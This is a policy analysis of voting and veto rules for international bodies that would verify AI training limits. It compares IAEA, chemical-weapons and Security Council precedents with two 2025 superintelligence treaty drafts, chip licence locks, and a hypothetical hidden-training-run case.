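Drafters can limit abuse in several ways without letting the inspected state cancel an inspection. Each of these gives that state, or the members judging a complaint, a narrower power that they could also misuse.

| Safeguard | What it allows | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Covering equipment or limiting which rooms and files inspectors see | Hiding the evidence itself |
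| Rejecting named inspectors | Refusing people the state suspects of spying | Rejecting the most capable inspectors |
| Annual limits | Refusing further visits once the quota is used up | Asking an ally to use up the quota |
| Penalties for abusive requests | Charging the accuser or suspending its rights | Frightening off honest accusers |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject names on the general list of inspectors, but it can't remove someone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. Otherwise, it could delay the visit by objecting to one person after another.

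Iran used this right to reject two inspectors in August 2025, according to the IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). After visiting the Fordow enrichment plant that May, the inspectors had taken pages describing its interior to Vienna, when they should have left them in the Agency's office at the plant. The Agency returned the pages within two weeks and expressed regret, but insisted that they did not compromise the plant's security and called the rejection unjustified. Iran had some reason to be sensitive, since American aircraft bombed Fordow in June, though no evidence connects the pages to the attack.

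Annual limits on inspections protect states from harassment. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and its neighbours, a state need not accept more than three inspections of a certain kind a year, or more than one from the same country. The limit per country prevents one rival from using the whole quota, but three governments friendly to the inspected state could still use it up early in the year, leaving no visits for its rivals. An AI agreement could avoid this by reserving some visits for each major rival.

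The test-ban treaty has the toughest penalties for abusive requests. Its Executive Council could make the requesting state pay costs, suspend that state's right to request inspections, and bar it from the Council for a time. Such penalties should apply only to requests made in bad faith. If a government risked losing its rights whenever inspectors found nothing, it would request an inspection only when it was nearly certain of a violation, and governments will seldom be that certain about a hidden training run.

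None of these safeguards would have stopped the eavesdropping in Iraq, if Gellman's account is right. The antennas sat in relay stations outside the inspected buildings, the eavesdropping involved no challenge request, and Iraq could not tell which technicians worked for the CIA. AI inspectors might also leave equipment behind, such as power meters or devices that record what chips are doing. The inspected state should be able to examine identical copies and take some apart before anyone installs the rest.

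### The IAEA's finding against Iran

Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency of letting hostile governments use it as a weapon. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its inspection agreement. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025), and two of the Board's 35 members did not vote. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States drafted the resolution, and that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it.

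The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places in Iran, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Board also accuses Iran of cleaning up locations and giving explanations that weren't credible in its resolution, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces under the same title as the later report. But the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and backed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

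Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The attacks lasted until 24 June and hit several nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the Agency's report "absolutely biased". Dawn reports that he said Israel had used the resolution as a "final pretext", and that the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had made the Agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression". Grossi replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an Agency report as permission for an attack, according to The National (2025). The Agency had said that it couldn't tell whether the programme was peaceful, but had not accused Iran of building a weapon.

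The order of events doesn't show that the vote led to the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. The resolution may still have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify, but the public record isn't enough to tell whether it did.

If the Board had needed consensus, Russia or China could have blocked the resolution, but not the Director General's report, which Baghaei also attacked and which anyone looking for a pretext could have cited. The Board had been passing resolutions about Iran's lack of cooperation since 2020, so the finding was hardly a sudden invention. But the majority chose when to make it, and the timing of an accusation can harm a government even if the accusation is true.

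A qualified majority would protect a minority without giving any single member a veto. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran complained that the Board had acted without consensus. The resolution would have failed by one vote if it had needed two thirds of all members, but it would have passed with 88% if it had needed two thirds of votes cast.

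Russia and China can still veto any Security Council action on the IAEA board's referral of Iran for nuclear non-compliance. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). UN sanctions had already returned through snapback a year earlier, so the referral could add little. Iran was therefore exposed to a majority finding by the IAEA board, but the veto protected it from a further Security Council penalty.

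### Inspections in Iran after the strikes

According to the IAEA, its inspectors stayed in Iran during the fighting, but it withdrew them for safety by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. In August it proposed that the Agency request inspections of undamaged sites "on a case by case basis", according to a report by Director General Rafael Grossi. For damaged sites, Iran would first submit a report, and it and the Agency would then have to negotiate new arrangements. This would have come close to giving Iran a veto over each visit. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, but he offered to discuss changes that took its security concerns into account.

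Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025. That October, Grossi said they were "gradually coming back", though not to every site where they should be, according to Iran International. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites. In June, Grossi insisted that inspections would happen, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By November, the Agency still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 and had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

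Before the 2025 strikes, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It is unclear how much has survived. The Agency can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The four Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

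Both positions have some merit. The attacks interrupted the inspections, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from the uranium that worries other governments most. No IAEA voting rule could have prevented either. But the episode may make other states warier of inspectors. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* warns that the strikes and Iran's criticism could weaken the Agency's work well beyond Iran. A government asked to declare its data centres might reasonably worry that a rival would use the information to choose targets.

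### Does a veto bring powerful states in?

Other members can't outvote a state that has a veto, so a veto should make joining more attractive. Weighted voting can do the same for states that get the most votes. The table shows how some international bodies protected great powers and which of those powers joined.

| Body | Protection for great powers | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Council | Unanimity on most matters | Britain, France and others | United States |
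| UN Security Council | Veto for five permanent members | All five | None |
| International Monetary Fund | Weighted votes | United States, China | Soviet Union |
| Intelsat (satellite communications) | Weighted votes | United States | Soviet Union, for decades |
| ITER (fusion research) | Weighted votes, unanimity on many issues | United States, China, Russia, EU | None |
| Chemical weapons organisation | No veto | United States, China, Russia | None |
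| International Criminal Court | No veto | Britain, France | United States, China, Russia |

The Security Council is the best example for supporters of the veto. In 1945 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted a council that could order military action against its wishes. At the founding conference, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show smaller states what would happen if they removed the veto.

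The United States stayed out of the League of Nations even though it would have had a permanent seat on a council that needed unanimity for most decisions. The Senate objected to the commitments in the League's covenant, and a veto in the council did not overcome those objections. By contrast, all three leading military powers joined the chemical weapons organisation without a veto, and its inspections are the closest in the table to those an AI agreement would need. However, chemical weapons mattered much less to these states than AI does now, so they had less to lose.

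The history of the International Criminal Court suggests that great powers most fear prosecutions of their own soldiers that they can't veto. During the 1998 negotiations, the United States wanted the Security Council to control which cases reached the court, which would have let it block such prosecutions. It didn't get this and has never joined. Still, a few cases can't show the effect of any one rule, because governments negotiate the voting rule and the substance of an agreement together, and they may refuse to join over the substance while complaining about the rule.

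States would find it hard to agree on weighted voting for an AI body. Votes in the International Monetary Fund follow the size of each economy, and major changes need 85% of the vote, which lets the United States block them alone. China would presumably reject any formula that gave only the United States this power. Basing votes on computing power would also give more votes to the states the agreement was meant to restrain.

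As a compromise, Intelsat's first agreements let European members delay important decisions but not block them permanently. According to Forethought, such a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without European votes. European members could use the delay to bargain. An AI body could give members a similar power to delay new computing limits, but for inspections the delay would have to last hours instead of weeks.

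Forethought also finds that the strictest voting rules usually apply to money, security and treaty amendments. An AI agreement might therefore attract the United States and China by giving each a veto over new limits and penalties but not over inspections. The body could then still establish facts, and vetoes harm verification most when they block fact-finding.

### Force without the Security Council's approval

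A state might want a veto to protect it from attack as well as from inspection. The argument is that a rival will find it harder to use force against a state the body can't condemn. Events in Iraq tested this argument twice, when Russia, China and France could block approval for a war.

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections on 5 August 1998 and its monitoring on 31 October. The United States and Britain wanted full disarmament before the UN lifted sanctions, according to Arms Control Today, while the other permanent members (Russia, France and China) preferred to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. On 16 December the inspectors left Baghdad, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. They didn't ask the Security Council for a new resolution, arguing that earlier ones gave them enough authority, so Russia and China had no resolution to veto. Iraq then kept inspectors out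 for almost four years.

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to comply. The following March, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said he needed months more. The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed a resolution to clear the way for war, but France and Russia threatened to veto it, and the sponsors probably lacked the nine votes they needed anyway. They withdrew it on 17 March. The invasion began three days later, and American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

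The threatened vetoes had some effect. Canada had said it would not join a war without a new resolution, and it stayed out. Many governments and lawyers considered the invasion illegal, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said so publicly in 2004. Blocking approval made the war politically harder for the United States and left it with fewer allies, but it didn't stop a state that was willing to accept those consequences. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran without asking the Council for approval.

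An AI agreement could address this fear more directly by banning attacks on declared data centres than by giving states a veto. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither has openly attacked a site on the other's list, although fear of nuclear war probably explains that at least as well as the agreement does.

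## Which decision rules have been proposed for AI verification bodies?

Two treaty drafts from 2025 contain detailed voting rules for a body that would verify limits on AI. Both are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until researchers know how to do it safely.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the ISIA draft) would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the coalition draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would put the United States and China at the head of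 a coalition that other states could join.

The two drafts share much of their wording, so the differences in their voting rules are probably deliberate. Both come from the same institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. People who want milder limits on AI might choose other rules.

Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require permission for runs above 10^22. Running at half speed, a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower figure in about two weeks and the higher one in about four years. States must move any larger cluster into a facility that the verification body monitors. The drafts describe these numbers as guesses.

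| Decision | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | Five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the director | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Permission for a run between the two limits | Agency staff, with silence for 30 days counting as approval | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
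| Exemption from the training limits | Two thirds | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Routine change to technical rules | Majority of those present and voting | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Urgent change to a limit | Director alone for 30 days, then a majority | Director alone for 30 days, then consensus |
| Amendment | No party votes against | Consensus of the council |

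### The ISIA draft's council of fifteen

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a council with the same make-up as the UN Security Council, with five permanent members and ten that serve two-year terms. But under Article III of the proposal, each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. Russia vetoed the Syria investigation in 2017 and the North Korea panel in 2024 at the Security Council. Both proposals would have passed under these rules, because each had at least 11 votes in favour.

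A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, which is eight votes if all fifteen members are counted. The article on voting does not bar an accused member from taking part in the vote. The accused member would need seven others to join it in voting no or abstaining to block an inspection.

An accused member could block an inspection more easily by staying away from the council than by voting no. The council can meet only if two thirds of its 15 members attend, so the accused and five allies could prevent a vote by not attending. Defeating the inspection in a vote would take eight members. Drafters could fix this by dropping the quorum for inspections while still requiring eight votes in favour.

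The rule for technical changes has a different weakness, which is that a few council members could change the computing limit for every party to the treaty. The agency's staff propose changes through the director, and the council has 24 hours to look for consensus. If it finds none, a majority of members "present and voting" decides. If ten members attend and four abstain, four of the six remaining votes could raise or lower the limit.

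By contrast, exempting a single kind of training, such as medical AI, requires the votes of two thirds of the council. Letting one hospital exceed the limit could therefore be harder than raising the limit for everyone, provided the director proposed the increase. This looks like an oversight. Drafters who worry about governments weakening the limits would do better to require two thirds for any increase and a simple majority for any reduction.

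Because appointing a director requires a two-thirds vote, six members can block an appointment. The article sets a four-year term but has no provision for a term that ends before the council agrees on a successor. The World Trade Organization's empty Appellate Body suggests that drafters should settle this in advance.

A conference of all the parties elects the council's ten rotating members and adopts the budget. Each party has one vote, but the article does not specify what share of the votes these decisions need.

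### Why the coalition draft gives two states a veto

The coalition's council must reach consensus to make any "proactive" decision. Scher and colleagues don't define "proactive", but the word presumably covers a finding that a member broke the agreement. If so, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the rule "unanimous consensus", which leaves unclear whether China would have to vote for an inspection or could let it go ahead by staying silent.

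Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly by pointing to the power of the United States and China. They argue that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that each would want a large say over the rules. A small council can also change the agreement quickly, because fewer governments have to consent. The draft does not specify which other states might join later, and according to MIRI's summary, the council may never grow beyond two members.

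The argument about power is stronger than the one about speed, because an accuser that one member refuses to support could seek other votes on the ISIA council but not on a council of two.

Scher and colleagues also argue that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to loosen its limits. It does, but it also makes it just as hard for governments to tighten a loose limit.

The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, where no member has a veto, as a model for its council. The two-state nuclear commissions are a much closer match to the proposed council, and their record is less encouraging when one side accuses the other.

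A companion essay, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), explains why rivals might cooperate by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances such as Britain's with the Soviet Union, which Winston Churchill supported despite a lifetime of opposing communism. If rival leaders today thought superintelligence was as dangerous as Nazi Germany, they might put their other quarrels aside.

The comparison with the wartime alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union helps explain why two governments might sign an AI agreement, but less about how they would check each other. Britain could see that the Soviet Union was fighting Germany because the German army was losing men in the east. In an AI agreement, each ally is also the one the other most suspects of breaking it. The essay accepts that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is. It considers it plausible that one government would be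 fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal, while the other would have only enough doubt to hesitate. A consensus rule would let the hesitant government veto any inspection the worried one wanted.

### Inspections that need a vote and monitoring that does not

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the two drafts have almost the same procedure. Any party can ask for an inspection. If the council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

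Both drafts replace the Convention's red-light rule with a green-light rule. The ISIA draft requires a majority in favour, and the coalition draft requires the consent of both leading powers. Scher and colleagues justify the inspections by arguing that parties will fear cheating unless cheaters face a credible threat of detection. Letting the suspect refuse seems to work against that aim, and their commentary on this article doesn't explain why refusal is allowed.

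Both drafts also require the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspection team. The inspected state would have a second veto if it could reject the team after the council had voted. The body would keep lists of approved inspectors, so the writers may intend governments to object to inspectors in advance, as they must under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drafters should make this explicit.

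Both drafts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory. The ISIA council could raise its limit by majority vote, but either leading power could keep the coalition's limit at 20.

Under the ISIA draft, states accept continuous monitoring of declared clusters, so most verification would not depend on challenge inspections. The monitoring could include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. The agency could also rerun some of a data centre's declared work on its own computers to see whether it gets the same result. The council does not vote on each visit. In this respect the system resembles New START's inspection quotas, except that the monitoring is continuous.

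If the ISIA's staff decide that they can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. This default is strong because a state that obstructs monitoring loses the use of its chips. The coalition draft has a similar rule, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. An American or Chinese veto might therefore keep a cluster running even though inspectors could not check it.

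Under the coalition draft, the United States and China would also run their own verification, using their intelligence services. The technical body would have to pass them everything it learned, unfiltered. A veto could stop a joint finding but would not keep the other government from seeing the evidence already collected. Scher and colleagues think the two powers would insist on making their own assessments anyway, and the experience of the nuclear treaties supports that view.

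### Who can approve a training run

The two drafts have opposite defaults for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Both require developers to report such a run before starting it. Under the ISIA draft, the run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, although a state may appeal a long delay to the director or the council.

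Under the coalition draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They check, among other things, that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list.

This gives the United States and China a veto over medium-sized AI projects everywhere in the coalition. If a Brazilian hospital wanted to train a large diagnostic model, a Chinese inspector could stop it for reasons unrelated to safety. Brazil could complain to the council, but China would have a veto there too. The draft allows the technical body to exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either country could veto an exemption.

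Requiring two approvals is meant to keep inspectors from approving a dangerous training run by mistake, since training cannot be undone, whereas a wrongly refused run can start later. The case for two approvals is therefore stronger for training runs than for inspections, where refusing is the dangerous mistake. But the inspectors could serve the same purpose if they had to give a technical reason for refusing a run and an independent panel heard appeals within a few days.

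### The director's thirty days

If waiting would create a security risk, both drafts let the director immediately change the computing limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Speed matters because AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations would achieve as much after one year as 3 × 10^24 operations do today, and as much after two years as 9 × 10^24. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A lawful run could match it after about 15 months under an unchanged limit. To keep the limit equally strict, the council would have to cut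 it to about 1.1 × 10^23 within two years.

Both drafts restrict research that makes training more efficient, so progress should be slower than this. Scher and colleagues expect that some of it may continue anyway, so their technical body would keep testing new models.

The director's power helps in an emergency but does little about slow erosion. A government that profits from the old limit can wait a month for it to return. One such government is enough to restore the old limit in the coalition, while opponents in the ISIA would need at least half of the votes cast.

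It is also unclear whether a member of the coalition's council must wait that long. The director's emergency power applies "immediately", but the same article gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the veto applies from the first day, the director can act only when neither power objects. The article also doesn't prevent a director from reissuing the same emergency change on day 31, which would make a temporary authority permanent.

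Drafters could reverse the default by letting an urgent change stand until the council cancels it. In a council of two, both governments would have to agree to restore the old limit. But this would make the director far more powerful, so the two governments would probably appoint someone who would never use the power.

Routine changes may be faster under the coalition draft than under the ISIA. The coalition's technical body can change many definitions and methods without a vote, as long as no council member vetoes the change, so a change can take effect even if governments pay no attention to it. The ISIA's council has to approve such changes by a majority.

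### Disputes and the use of force

The drafts also share a timetable for disputes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says the timetable is again modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days. It explains that the limit was halved because software changes so quickly, and that even five days may be too long.

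If the dispute continues, the council can investigate and rule on it. After finding a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include military strikes on data centres and sabotage by cyberattack.

Under both drafts, however, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may strike alone, as a last resort, without the council's permission. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The council reviews the strike only afterwards. In the ISIA, a majority could find the strike unjustified, but in the coalition, the United States or China could presumably veto such a finding about its own strike.

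The coalition draft requires a suspected state's consent before an inspection, but it does not require anyone's consent before an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that stating the danger openly makes deterrence clearer. They hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for the council's ruling. But if a veto blocks both the inspection and the ruling, the accuser must decide whether to strike using only its own intelligence. An inspection rule that the suspect could not block would reduce the risk of a war over a mistaken accusation.

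### What the other parties can decide

An ISIA party has much more control over amendments than a coalition member without a council seat. Under Article XIV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties formally consider a proed amendment only if one third of them support it, and a single vote against defeats it. An amendment that the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so governments that stay silent count as consenting.

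Letting any one party block an amendment protects small states from new obligations that they did not accept, but it also makes the main text very hard to fix. With about 190 parties, at least one would probably object to almost anything important. Changing the voting procedures also takes an amendment, so one government could stop the quorum problem from ever being fixed. The proposal limits the damage by letting the council change most technical definitions by majority vote.

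The coalition's council adopts amendments by consensus, and they then take effect for all parties. Parties outside the council can suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the council's debates if invited, but they cannot vote. Under both drafts, they can leave after a year's notice, during which they must hand over or disable their large chip clusters. Past arms control treaties usually required less notice and let a departing state keep whatever it owned.

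France or India would therefore have to trust that the United States and China would never agree on a rule that hurt them. The technical body would also share information about their declared training runs with both of those countries, whereas the ISIA would normally keep such information to itself. In return, only council members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, but that probably wouldn't be enough compensation for a country with its own AI industry.

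Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join as a state if China led the coalition. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear program, which international inspectors visit under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan would accept the rules and the inspectors without a vote on either.

MIRI expects any adoption of the coalition draft to be gradual. In its suggested path, the United States and China first make joint promises. They later set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and then negotiate limits and test how to verify them. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. The early steps need no voting rule, because each government decides for itself what to disclose.

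### Other proposals

Some proposals for AI treaties postpone the choice of decision rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above a set amount of computing power and included a commitment to negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. Governments would therefore have accepted the limit before settling the hardest questions about who could block an inspection. This order makes signing easier, but the ban could take effect before anyone can check compliance, and states that prefer this can prolong the talks.

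Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan"*, focuses on how governments would write the treaty. He notes that the 1946 plan for atomic energy never won the agreement of all five states with a Security Council veto, and recommends an open assembly of governments instead. One such assembly wrote the US constitution in 1787. The existing union could change its rules only if all thirteen states agreed, but the new constitution took effect once nine had ratified it, and only among the states that had ratified.

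An assembly can adopt a treaty over one government's objection, as the UN General Assembly did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot make that government join. The US Constitution needed only nine of the thirteen states to take effect, and those nine could have formed a useful union without the other four. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out one of the two countries that most need inspecting.

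Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* deals with a different kind of body, in which several countries would jointly build AI that matches human abilities. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation with weighted votes. Forethought expects such a project to be more feasible than one led by the UN and less likely to get stuck in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

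A body that verifies a US–China agreement needs China as a member, while a development project could perhaps succeed without it. Weighted votes also suit a joint business better than they suit an inspectorate, because members of a business can earn votes by investing.

### Approval rules built into chips

Engineers could also build a voting rule into the chips. Governments would hold digital keys that the chips need in order to run, so a shutdown would not depend on the owner obeying a council's order.

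Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make withdrawal harder. In the first, American and Chinese officials install off-switches in each other's large clusters, so that either side can permanently disable the other's. In the second, new chips need a licence that several governments must keep renewing. If a state left the agreement, the others could refuse to renew, and its chips would stop working. The third is to put important data centres in neutral countries, which could seize them. The coalition draft leaves out all three in favour of milder forms of deterrence.

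In outline, a licence would be a short digital message that names the chips it covers and the date it expires. Each government would sign it with a secret key, and the chip would check the signatures before accepting the message. The chip's designers would decide how many signatures the chip requires. Engineers call a requirement for m signatures from n key-holders an "m of n" rule.

The governments can also share a single key so that none of them ever holds all of it. For a "2 of 3" rule, suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 with each step. The first government is given the line's height after one step (11), the second its height after two (15), and the third its height after three (19). Any two governments can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One government alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point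 could start anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, and can produce a signature without ever putting the key together.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a more ambitious design, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Changing the rules would require signatures from several parties. If they could not agree, the old rules would stay in force, so the choice of default rules would matter as much as it does in a council.

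If all the governments must sign to renew a licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, whereas if all must sign a shutdown order, any one can keep the chips running by refusing. More generally, when m of n signatures are required, any n − m + 1 governments can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign a renewal, or prevent one by refusing to sign a shutdown order. The table applies this to five key-holders.

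| Rule | Governments needed to shut chips down | Governments needed to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 must renew the licence | 1 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 must renew | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 must renew | 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 must order a shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 must order a shutdown | 4 | 2 |
| All 5 must order a shutdown | 5 | 1 |

Under the "3 of 5" renewal rule, a government that does nothing helps to shut the chips down, while under the "3 of 5" shutdown rule it helps to keep them running. This matters because governments miss deadlines. Suppose each of the five independently has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any month because of a strike, a cyberattack or an office mistake. If all five must renew every month, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. If four signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1%, and if three are enough, to about 0.01%.

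With only two key-holders, no such compromise exists. If both the United States and China must renew the chips' authorization, either can shut the chips down by refusing. If both must order a shutdown, the chips' owner can block it, so the switch is useless against a violator. A neutral third key-holder would allow a two-of-three rule, but the two powers would have to agree on who it was, just as they would have to agree on who held a casting vote on a commission.

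With a 90-day licence, a state that started a prohibited two-month training run on the first day could finish it before its chips stopped working. A weekly licence would stop the run much sooner, but the governments could miss any of 52 renewal deadlines a year. Licences could instead cover a fixed number of operations, so that a chip doing heavy training would use up its allowance faster than one answering users' questions.

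North Korea and Russia could refuse inspectors because inspections need the host's cooperation. No council can solve that problem, but chip locks would, because a chip's licence lapses without the host's cooperation. However, the owner still has the chips in its own buildings and could try to remove the lock. Scher and colleagues warn that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and that owners of existing chips could decline to install an update. Locks would therefore work best on new chips, and inspectors would still have to find the old ones.

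A working lock would also create new dangers. Hospitals, banks and armies increasingly run on AI, and a rival able to switch off their chips could threaten all of them during a crisis unrelated to AI. Each power would have a strong reason to keep a secret reserve of unlocked chips, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Locks that applied only to large training runs, and not to ordinary use of existing models, would be less useful for blackmail, but they would require hardware that can reliably tell the two apart.

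## How would the proposed rules handle a suspected hidden training run?

Suppose the coalition draft has taken effect, and one of its two leading powers finds a windowless building in the other that draws about 14 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No data centre has been declared at that address. Sales records also show that several thousand chips never reached the sites their buyers declared. The first power suspects a secret training run, but the building might hold ordinary servers that the agreement doesn't cover.

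A site of this size is near the limit of what a government can expect to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The number of chips also determines how long inspectors have before a run ends. The table assumes that the chips work at half their top speed.

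| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations (the limit) | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Real runs tend to be slower than the table assumes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The company says the main run lasted just under two months on about 2,000 chips, while the table's assumptions would give five weeks. Meta took somewhat under three months to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, on 16,000 chips. Companies rarely publish such figures for newer frontier models.

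Scher and colleagues think a training run at the limit would be too small to be dangerous with 2025 methods, so the accuser would mainly worry about a run ten or a hundred times larger. Such a run would take three weeks to eight months on 10,000 chips, so inspectors who arrived within a week of its start could still stop it.

### The case under the coalition draft

The case would go through these steps:

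1. The accuser sends its complaint to the suspect, the director and the council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge it.
2. The suspect has five days to explain. It replies that the building handles government payrolls.
3. The accuser doesn't believe this and asks the council for a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council's answer.
4. The council needs consensus, and its only two members are the accuser and the suspect. The suspect objects, so there is no inspection.

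If the suspect had agreed, it would have had 24 hours to open the building to a team that both states had approved.

Even with an instant vote, this route takes six days, during which 10,000 chips could do 2.6 times the permitted computation. The accuser could save five of those days by requesting the inspection at once, since the article on inspections doesn't require waiting for an explanation.

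Requesting an inspection early would also help preserve evidence. An operator can erase logs in hours, but 10,000 chips are harder to remove because they fill about 1,250 servers, weighing around 160 tonnes in total. Inspectors would only have to count the chips, because any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s breaks the agreement, whatever it computes. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site only after the council has called for an inspection. During the five days allowed for an explanation, the suspect could remove the servers by lorry while the accuser could only watch by satellite.

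The rule works best when the accusation is false and the suspect has nothing else in the building to hide, because the suspect might then agree to an inspection to clear its name.

### How the draft departs from its chemical weapons model

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and quote its provision giving each party "the right to request an on-site challenge inspection". They omit the rest of the sentence, which also gives the party a right "to have this inspection conducted anywhere without delay". The coalition draft includes the right to request an inspection but not the right to have it conducted.

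The coalition draft could not copy the Convention's red-light rule unchanged, because excluding both the accuser and the suspect would leave no one on the council to vote.

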